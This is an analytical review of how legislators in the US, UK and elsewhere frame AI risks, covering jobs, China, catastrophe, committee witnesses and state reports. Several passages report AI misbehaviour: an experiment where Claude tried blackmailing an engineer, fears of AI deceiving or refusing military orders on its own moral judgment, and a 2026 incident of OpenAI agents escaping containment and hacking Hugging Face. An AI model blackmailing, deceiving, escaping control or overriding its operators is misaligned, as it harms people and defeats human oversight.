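After adjusting for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg found that members of governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition members to discuss AI and work, to present AI as an opportunity and to call for investment. Opposition members were more likely to describe a threat and to want regulation. The two sides proposed training about equally often. Governments have to answer for growth and usually have an AI strategy to defend, which could explain the difference, but Chueri and Törnberg don't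 claim that entering office changes what a party says.

They treat the government–opposition gap as secondary to ideology. Procházka reached nearly the opposite conclusion from speeches about robot taxation, progressive taxation, basic income and reskilling, using language models to classify whether each speaker supported or opposed the policy. Members of governing parties were 35 to 37 percentage points more likely to be supportive than opposition members. Moving one point to the right on a ten-point ideological scale changed the probability by at most about one percentage point, so moving across the whole scale would change it by at most about ten. With both measures standardised, being in government mattered four to six times as much as ideology.

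Much of the contradiction probably comes from differences in what the studies measure. Whether a member supports a policy on the floor depends heavily on who proposed it, because governing parties defend their own bills and opposition parties attack them. Describing AI as a threat or an opportunity commits a member to much less. The subjects also differ, since many of the speeches in Procházka's data are about taxes and never mention AI. His data end in 2022, so they largely miss the period after ChatGPT that Chueri and Törnberg cover.

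Some of the policy speeches in Procházka's data would also be hard to classify as hopeful or worried. In 8,425 of the 8,628 speeches where the speaker's position and tone conflicted, the speaker supported the policy in a negative tone. Members often endorse a measure by dwelling on the problem it is meant to solve, so a government member might sound alarmed about job losses while defending the government's own retraining scheme.

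### The radical right and its voters

Research on voters gives reason to expect alarm about AI from the radical right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* that people more exposed to automation were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for influences such as nativism and globalisation.

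The pattern also extends to some graduates. *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025) used a survey of 27 OECD countries from October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Graduates who thought technology would probably replace them within five years were about three percentage points more likely to support a populist or radical-right party. People without a degree showed no such effect.

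In parliament, however, radical-right members present AI as an opportunity about as often as the mainstream right does and mention threats only slightly more often. Chueri and Törnberg attribute this to the arguments these parties already use. Arguments about national competition, sovereignty and the danger of falling behind lead easily to calls for adopting AI quickly, while workplace rules and the rights of organised labour have never been prominent in radical-right speeches.

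Another possibility is that AI threatens different voters than robots did. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) found that 62 of the 100 US counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, mainly because of the kinds of jobs people do there. European evidence conflicts. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support the populist right and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that they expect AI to raise their pay. But *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, links exposure to AI with more support for the radical right.

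The second European result may be consistent with what radical-right members say. The extra support is attributed partly to falling trust in politics and partly to voters who blame migrants for losses that technology causes. A party that gains votes this way has little reason to criticise the technology.

Raising the issue may also be a poor tactic for any party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested competing political narratives about AI and automation. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences as intended but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. A challenger party that needs angry supporters would do better with another subject. These results fit the low share of speeches on AI and work in every party family, though they can't explain why the radical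 right is so positive when it does discuss AI and work.

Any finding about the radical right also depends on which parties are counted as part of it. Knotz found the US Republicans and the British Conservatives hard to classify. He counted the Republicans as radical right and the Conservatives as mainstream, and his results hardly changed when he tried other combinations. The choice could matter more in parliamentary data, since members of the US Congress are among the most optimistic about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg left out parties they could not classify with confidence. Of the 5,317 speeches, 85.5% came from parties in the seven families they compared.

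### Other chambers and other coders

The data covers only floor speeches in lower houses, which leaves out some of the people most worried about jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders and the peers who wrote the British copyright amendments are missing because they sit in upper houses. Sanders's committee staff published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The data also excludes committee work, where members question employers and unions. Chueri and Törnberg checked whether Singapore and Taiwan, which had a very large number of speeches, were driving the results, and found that leaving them out changed nothing important.

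Gemini alone did the coding, and previous research on such coding shows that the choice of model or prompt can reverse a conclusion. The large differences here are fairly safe. If Gemini mislabeled one speech in ten at random, a true threat share of 90% would appear as 82% and a true share of 33% as about 36%, so such errors would shrink the gap between the radical left and the right without removing it. The modest gap between government and opposition is less safe. So is any result that depends on errors being equally common for every party, because a model might find threats more readily in the vocabulary of the left. Hiding the party's name reduces this risk, but the speech itself often reveals the party.

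Procházka's tests suggest that problems are more likely to come from the prompt than from the choice of model. Two models did equally well on the same material, but when he asked for a label without first having the model reason about the speaker's position, it put many genuine positions in the neutral category. A more cautious prompt could therefore change which speeches Chueri and Törnberg count as having a clear diagnosis.

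They also warn that speech does not directly measure enacted policy, which also depends on coalition bargaining, courts, civil servants, unions and employers. In Britain, for example, copyright took up hours of Commons debate on the data bill, and well-known entertainers backed the Lords' demand that AI developers disclose which protected works they use. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) reports that the Commons rejected the amendments, and that the version both Houses agreed on 11 June 2025 instead required the government to assess the economic impact within nine months.

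## Catastrophic risk in legislators' own statements

Chueri and Törnberg counted only speeches that connect AI to work, so their 5,317 speeches exclude any that warned of human extinction without mentioning work. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of catastrophic framing for any parliament. The evidence about which legislators use this framing comes from a survey of the US Congress that language models carried out, and from transcripts and reports of particular sittings.

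### A survey of the whole US Congress

The January 2026 survey used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to search the web for every sitting member of Congress's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work), how much they worried that AI threatens humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The survey plots these scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

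Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members, from both parties, took AGI seriously. Concern about humanity's survival had little relation to ideology, although most of the members who scored highest on it were Democrats. Members across the political spectrum were thinking about China, but the most conservative were more likely to treat it as the only issue that mattered.

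The survey includes short profiles of 21 members who take AGI seriously, and they divide by party more clearly than the plots do:

| What the member worries about | Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, at least to some degree | 10 | 4 |
| Mainly losing a race with China | 1 | 6 |

Both rows include legislators who expect very powerful AI. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who began a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity deserves attention. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who applied neural networks to particle physics in the 1990s, has grown more worried over the past five years because he thinks AI could develop the ability to deceive,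 as many living things have.

The scores are less reliable for individuals than for Congress as a whole. Dan Crenshaw's "maybe" on safety is based on a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI. Jill Tokuda's place on the list is based on very few statements. The author checked quotations and found at least one small mistake, then spot-checked GPT-4o's scores and judged them reasonable but noisy. No human coder scored the members independently, so there is no kappa or F1 score to measure the model's reliability.

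The searches also covered the whole web, including interviews and podcasts, and were not a systematic review of the legislative record. They could easily miss a backbencher whose only speech on AI got no press, placing that member among the 151, while they would find many statements from a senator with a busy press office. The survey is therefore a decent guide to which members have spoken publicly about AGI, but not to how often they do so in Congress or what else they talk about when they do.

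### The June 2025 hearing

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead, recorded in its official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, played a film clip that he said showed a "rogue AI army" free from human control. He announced an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people.

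In the same speech, Krishnamoorthi warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI. A coder allowed only one label for the speech would have to choose between loss of human control over AI and Chinese control of it.

One of the witnesses, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, separated the two by arguing that the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and in a second race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them.

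Including Krishnamoorthi, at least four of the 16 members present, two from each party, raised the danger of AI acting against its makers or developing beyond their control. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter report, quotes Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asking whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, brought up an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that carries out its own research.

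Most of the hearing was about other topics, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi's member-by-member account. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, asked about workers in her district. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the patchwork of state laws. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, did talk about superintelligence, but said the first country to reach it would probably become the century's superpower. Tokuda asked her question about loss of control last and left no time for an answer.

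*The US Must Win the AI Race*, a press release the House Select Committee on the CCP issued the week of the hearing, describes the session as focused on the CCP's AI and America's technological future. A year later, Rep. André Carson, a Democrat who had attended, opened another hearing by saying the first had shown that the stakes of the competition with China "could not be higher", according to the transcript from his office.

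Members can attach almost any policy to the China argument, which gives it an advantage over the extinction argument. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) gives examples from several committees. Republicans used the race to argue for lighter regulation, faster permits and more coal power, while Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to argue for tighter limits on chip exports. Ted Cruz was already making the argument at a hearing in 2016. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, complained that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it.

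### Three occasions in spring 2026

Sanders made the longest statement about catastrophe in the Senate that spring, in a speech on 25 February that was mostly about other subjects (Congressional Record, 2026). He told senators early on that superintelligent AI could escape human control and threaten the human race, then turned to billionaires and jobs. He quoted Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the heads of AI companies on the replacement of workers, and cited his own committee report on job losses. After discussing the meaning of work and teenagers who befriend chatbots, he returned to the existential threat.

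By a rough count, a sixth of the speech's 2,400 words concern loss of control and a third concern jobs. Sanders also rejected the argument about China outright. He said of the contest, "That is not a race anyone should win," and saw nothing to gain from beating another country to mass unemployment or a planet-destroying machine.

Sanders proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which he said would give democracy time to catch up. His reasons included workers' interests, safety and the price of electricity. A researcher could not tell from the proposal alone which of these concerns had led him to make it.

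Six days later, on 3 March, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help", on how AI can make work safer and more productive and improve care. The committee promised real-world success stories in its notice, *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*. In the opening statement published by the committee, Ted Budd, the subcommittee's Republican chairman from North Carolina, first framed AI as an opportunity, predicting safer workplaces, higher output and better wages. He also warned that China was well placed to spread AI quickly.

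*Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), from the political news platform Legis1, interprets the session as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios. Its headline states this more strongly than Budd's published remarks do. But the chosen topic left little room to discuss catastrophe. Three of the four witnesses came from companies that sell AI or robots, and they talked about diagnosing patients and running factories.

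The House roundtable of 16 April left much more room for discussing catastrophic risk. Members of an Oversight subcommittee met company executives and academics to discuss AI and American power, and an Associated Press report carried by Newsday describes a turn "toward the existential". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us but that the government should fund safety research seriously.

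*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a report republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, carries a headline about fears of "destruction". Of the eight members it quotes or describes, only Crane asked about literal destruction. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress ignored AI's effects on ordinary people. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pictured a house on fire in ten years because Congress had failed to set rules. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about sensitive government data in chatbots, and William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about fake pornography. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised an automated factory as the closest thing to Star Trek he had seen.

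John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was afraid that an AI system might reach its own moral conclusion and refuse to let American forces take lethal action, which is a fear of losing control of AI.

### What a word search would miss

Nobody seems to have published a count of "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control" in the Congressional Record, Hansard or the debates of the European Parliament. Suter and colleagues cover the European Parliament but report broad themes such as ethical governance. A count is feasible for the Congressional Record, since Decker processed all of it for *Who Uses AI in Congress*, a study of how widely members use AI to write their speeches.

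An exact search for these three terms would also miss relevant statements. Sanders's February speech, the Senate's longest warning of the season, contains none of them because he said "superintelligent", "existential threat" and "lose control". The search would also miss the question Crane asked at the roundtable and the June 2025 opening statement by Krishnamoorthi, who had warned of a rogue AI army. It would find Beall, a witness at the 2025 hearing, and Tokuda, a member, who both used "superintelligence" and "loss of control" there.

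Adding "existential" to the search terms would catch Sanders, but also members who call a tariff an existential threat to farmers. "Extinction" on its own would bring in debates about wildlife. A usable count would need a broad list of terms and a coder to remove the false hits, the procedure Chueri and Törnberg used for the topic of work. The coder would also need separate categories for AI that escapes control, criminals or terrorists who use AI to kill, and a rival country that develops advanced AI first. The senators around Mitt Romney who proposed a framework for extreme risks in 2024 were concerned with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). These risks fit the catastrophic framing even though they don't require AI to escape control.

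Without such a count, no one can say what share of speeches about AI mention catastrophe, or whether that share has grown faster than talk of jobs. The transcripts do show that members of both American parties have raised catastrophic risk on the record, so the concern is not limited to one senator or to witnesses. Even in the June 2025 hearing and the April roundtable, which drew attention for their talk of disaster, most members talked about other subjects.

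### Signatures and debates at Westminster

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, asks British parliamentarians to sign a statement on extinction risk. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026). Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost evenly between the two Houses, and 32 from the devolved legislatures. About 7% of the 650 members of the Commons had signed. The article was written by members of a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and it acknowledges the conflict of interest.

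The number of signatories reflects the campaign's reach at least as much as members' opinions. ControlAI's staff held more than 160 meetings, and just under half of the politicians they met who had not already backed the cause went on to sign. A legislator who was never approached can't be counted as unconcerned. The statement is also cautious about extinction. Signatories affirm that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority, while the statement's direct claim is that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security.

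Some signatures have led to speeches in Parliament. Peers raised superintelligence on at least four days between 8 January and 3 February 2026. In the first debate, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes Hansard. His tabled question cited a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might evade human control. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate listed privacy, bias and misinformation first among AI's risks.

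The fullest discussion took place on 29 January, when Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support. Speakers who agreed on the danger differed on what to do about it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, warned that a superintelligence might eliminate humans for being an obstacle, and called a moratorium and binding rules "our only hope". The Bishop of Hereford also supported a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, feared "a catastrophe for humanity" and would have liked a moratorium, but thought it impossible while Donald Trump was president. She asked for company audits and for researchers to report to the government.

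Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's party, hoped the government had no plan to suppress the technology and spent his speech on whether the media regulator Ofcom could cope with it. A researcher coding these speeches would probably record most of the peers as describing a catastrophic risk, but their responses range from a ban to better regulators.

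The government steered the subject back towards ordinary regulation. Three days earlier, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told Hunt that people still disputed what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In its reply to the moratorium debate, the government accepted that AI must remain controllable but said that existing regulators should deal with most systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

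On 3 February Lord Ranger, a Conservative, turned a question about superintelligence to small businesses. He told the House that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, but that British firms were already in "a global battle" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Seven months later OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said the model might already qualify as AGI.

### Warnings from inside the companies

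Legislators who raise the risk of catastrophe usually rely on people with technical standing. Hunt quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the government's AI Security Institute. Sanders, who reminded the Senate that he had failed physics in college, cited Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Warnings from people who build these systems are therefore useful to legislators, who in the summer and autumn of 2026 could point to both warnings and incidents.

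In July, during a safety exercise, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, to find answers to a task. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, the Texas Republican from the 2025 hearing, introduced a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous AI. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the incident.

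Sanders announced on 3 September that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and notes that he also referred to the Hugging Face attack. In early September, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. He told the Commons that nobody knows how to control such systems. Bills from individual British members very rarely become law.

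The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Sanders responded that the people building the technology admitted the danger and "that is why" he would soon introduce his ban. He had announced the ban days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation strengthened his argument for a decision he had already made.

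Coxon's warning may have had more effect on senators who had been less outspoken. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) relays a report that Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Republicans Cruz and John Thune, mainly because of Coxon's resignation. Cruz had spent a decade describing AI as a race with China. The report relies on unnamed people close to the talks. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for national safety rules in the same week, so the resignation was not the only pressure on the senators. Republicans were also reacting to the July attack. Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about it and called the company's conduct "reckless".

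Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, published their bill on 23 September. Several AI company employees endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said that on the current path the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced AI work until the department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years.

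Catastrophe is much more central to the September bill than it was to Sanders's speech in February, when his case for a data centre moratorium rested as much on jobs and electricity bills as on loss of control. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on far milder rules. Trump was also resisting calls for more oversight, even from the heads of AI companies.

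## Committee hearings: who testifies and what they say

At committee hearings, the scientists and company insiders whom legislators often quote can testify directly. Stanford HAI counted 5 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. In 2025 there were 102.

The mix of witnesses has changed too. Stanford HAI reports it for each two-year Congress, though the latest column covers only 2025.

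| Witnesses from | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 13% | 19% | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Government | 35% | 17% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Academia | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| Other | 26% | 30% | 28% | 33% | 38% |

Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group of witnesses in 2025, although the "other" category is one percentage point larger. The percentages work out to 38 industry witnesses and 39 "other" witnesses. Calling industry the largest group is fair if "other" is a leftover category. It includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, so it could contain both a civil liberties group and a think tank that opposes regulation.

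Congress may be hearing from more officials even though government's share of witnesses has fallen. The smallest total consistent with all four percentages for 2017–18 is 23 witnesses, including eight officials and three people from industry. If that was the total, Congress heard from more officials in 2025 alone (10) than in those two years together, but the number of industry witnesses grew much faster.

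Congress invites witnesses to discuss national security more often than the workforce. From 2017 to 2025 the House heard 49 witnesses on national security and defence, 20 on users' risks and rights, 18 on privacy and legal questions, and 15 on education and the workforce. The Senate heard 25 on national security and no more than 16 on any of the other three subjects. The difference is partly because several committees deal with security, whereas jobs belong mainly to one committee in each chamber.

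Like the themes of floor speeches, these categories are a poor guide to framing. "Education and workforce" covers schools as well as jobs. The largest category, general AI governance, has 113 witnesses across both chambers and could include any of the four risk framings. There is no category for loss of control over AI, so a hearing on extinction would probably fall under governance or security.

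### Six hearings in one Senate subcommittee

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses what witnesses and senators said in six hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The hearings lasted 15 hours in total, with 21 witnesses, and covered general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders.

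Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, marked passages of one to six lines that expressed common ideas about AI, and wrote memos on which understandings of AI the participants shared. Leach's reading drew on Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and Langdon Winner, who described how faith in progress can hide a technology's harms. In Winner's example, a mechanical tomato harvester eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in California, and many people dismissed its opponents as enemies of technology.

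One of the three shared narratives Leach found is that AI will bring enormous benefits, which makes its present harms seem worth accepting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that the company hoped to help cure cancer one day, but admitted that its current systems couldn't. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat.

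Another narrative is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the AI "genie" was already out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. Leach argues that this belief makes limits on development seem pointless. Blumenthal, for example, said of the pause that experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

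The remaining narrative, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies build AI that serves the country's interests and values. Witnesses used it to argue for light regulation. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, warned against China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with Europe's rights-based model and America's market-based one. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so that Congress would not hinder innovation.

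Some of Leach's examples read differently in the full transcripts. To illustrate the benefits narrative, Leach quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more. In his next sentence, Russell cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control. Leach also treats Amy Klobuchar's phrase "American way of putting things in place" as nationalism, but Klobuchar was urging Congress to write its own safeguards so that it wouldn't have to defer to other countries.

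Leach reports that Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would spread the values of the Communist Party. Coons then asked whether the EU's approach to regulation was the right one, and IBM's Montgomery replied that the AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation. Concern about national rivalry could therefore support a case for regulation, and IBM's preferred approach wasn't especially American.

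Leach's strongest claim is that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that slowed AI or limited the companies' power. Yet Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence, and Blumenthal proposed licensing and outside audits. Leach could reply that licensing would suit OpenAI, which could afford to comply, better than smaller rivals. But that reply is about whom the rules would favour, and it doesn't change the fact that both men proposed them.

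### How far the reading can be trusted

Leach gives examples of each narrative but doesn't say how many passages expressed it, so a reader can't tell whether inevitability came up five times or fifty. Leach also reports no second coder, and set out to look for understandings shaped by industry, which made finding them more likely than noticing senators who resisted. Unlike a word count, close reading can trace an idea from one speaker to another, as with Blumenthal's missing caveat about cancer.

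Leach writes in the abstract that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the witness list only partly supports this. Eight of the 21 witnesses (38%) are labelled simply as tech industry, which is about the same as industry's share of all congressional witnesses in 2025. Adding the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach places in both academia and industry, brings the share to almost half. Both argued for strict regulation. Leach also writes that industry supplied "ten of sixteen participants", but the list has 21.

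Some witnesses at the last hearing are even harder to classify. They included former employees of Google and OpenAI (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Counting them as industry would raise the share again, although the subcommittee invited them as insiders, not as company representatives.

The choice of hearings also limits the conclusions. Both leaders of the subcommittee were critics of the big technology companies, and two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, which brought in news executives and a state election official. Another Senate committee was discussing AI in government on the morning of the first hearing. The nine people who testified to the subcommittee in 2023 equal about 7% of that year's witnesses. None of the 21 witnesses at the six hearings came from a trade union, though the printed record of the first hearing includes a letter from a member of the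 Alphabet Workers Union.

### Who raised each risk first

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blumenthal opened the first of the six hearings, on 16 May 2023, by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading a text written by ChatGPT. The text warned about biased algorithms, disinformation and the exploitation of personal data. Blumenthal had asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes, and its answer cited his record on data privacy and discrimination.

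Blumenthal named housing discrimination and fraud among AI's harms, but said job loss was perhaps "the biggest nightmare". Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Neither mentioned extinction in his opening statement.

Blumenthal began his questions by quoting Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs, saying that future work would be better. Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear and that it wasn't unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", without explaining how.

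In July Blumenthal brought up extinction himself in his opening statement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records him describing AI that escaped control or helped to create pandemic viruses, and saying that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced these fears. This time all three witnesses talked about catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic divided the risks by how soon they might arrive. He said bias, privacy problems and misinformation were already here, the misuse of biology might be two or three years away, and AI threatening humanity on its own would come later. He spent most of his statement on biological weapons.

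Bengio warned that people could lose control of superhuman AI, possibly within a few years. Later in the hearing he estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. Russell called bias, disinformation and effects on employment well-recognised risks, then turned to his own subject, how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves.

| Risk | First raised in May 2023 | First raised in July 2023 | Witnesses who mentioned it in opening statements |
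|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Blumenthal, quoting Altman | Blumenthal, citing written testimony | Amodei, Bengio, Russell |
| Jobs | Blumenthal | Blumenthal | Altman (as an opportunity), Russell |
| Privacy | Blumenthal's recording | Hawley | Marcus, Amodei |
| Bias | Blumenthal's recording | Amodei | Montgomery, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio, Russell |

Senators were first in seven of the eight cases, mostly because the chairman speaks before anyone else. Blumenthal had also read the witnesses' testimony before the July hearing, so he got the idea of extinction from them. The topics witnesses chose to include in a short statement, and those senators then asked about, are more informative than who was first.

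Job loss was mainly the senators' concern. Altman promised "fantastic jobs" in his opening statement, and Russell mentioned employment only in a list. When Blumenthal asked about job loss in May, the witnesses disagreed. Montgomery recommended training, while Marcus thought AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years.

In July, Hawley raised a different labour issue, the working conditions of people who help to build AI. He cited a Wall Street Journal report on contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. A coder looking for fears of unemployment could miss this exchange.

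Five of the six witnesses mentioned bias at the outset, but senators spent more time on elections, copyright, the power of large companies and, in July, the supply of chips from Taiwan. Senators who raised unfair treatment used their own examples. In May Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, was concerned that researchers had tested the fairness of language models mostly in English. In July Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, described how the singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before a woman's song appeared.

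Privacy questions came from both parties and often merged with other subjects. In May, Hawley asked whether AI trained on personal data would learn to hold people's attention and manipulate them, and Altman agreed that this was a concern. Blackburn combined privacy and copyright in a single question, asking how OpenAI would protect a singer's data and songs. A coder would have to decide whether to count her question as a privacy framing.

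### Altman's return in 2025

Altman's later testimony shows how much the occasion affects what a witness says. On 8 May 2025 he appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who had also testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee. The other two witnesses ran the chip company AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged a hands-off approach, a marked change for Altman, who had earlier asked Congress for a federal agency to license and audit AI models (Fortune, 2025).

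The hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", which invited testimony about winning, and Republicans controlled the Senate by then. It is therefore hard to know how far Altman had changed his mind and how far he was adapting to his audience. The four executives made up about a tenth of the year's 38 industry witnesses. Their testimony fits Leach's account of AI nationalism better than the senators' remarks in 2023 do, because the executives used the race as a reason for government not to interfere.

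### What state committees leave out

Many American states have set up committees to study AI, and the committees' reports show which harms members still include after hearing from experts. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published a report. All of these reports date from 2023 or later, except Vermont's, which appeared in 2020.

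The researchers sorted every risk in the reports into the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents. They counted a statement only if it described a danger. "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted, but "data privacy is important" did not. A single mention counted as much as a whole chapter. The numbers of reports below are calculated from the published percentages.

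| Harm | State reports that mention it | Documents in the catalogue that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 11 (61%) | 63% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 9 (50%) | 17% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 9 (50%) | 51% |
| Loss of privacy | 8 (44%) | 59% |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 8 (44%) | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3 (16%) | 57% |
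| Environmental harm | 3 (16%) | 38% |
| Loss of human agency | 1 (5%) | 33% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 0 | 48% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. The table is probably correct, because no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the catalogue is uneven, because its documents were included for classifying AI risks. A state report may have had no reason to list them all. Comparing harms within the reports avoids this problem. Eleven committees named discrimination, but none mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, the danger at the centre of Russell's testimony.

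The committees' responsibilities partly explain why the reports don't mention extinction. States run schools, police forces and benefit offices, where a biased program can harm residents directly, while defence is a federal matter. Ten of the 18 reports were meant to improve government services with AI. Most also came out before the incidents of 2026 that members of Congress cited when they introduced bills on dangerous AI. The omission may therefore reflect the reports' purpose and date more than any judgement that the risk is small.

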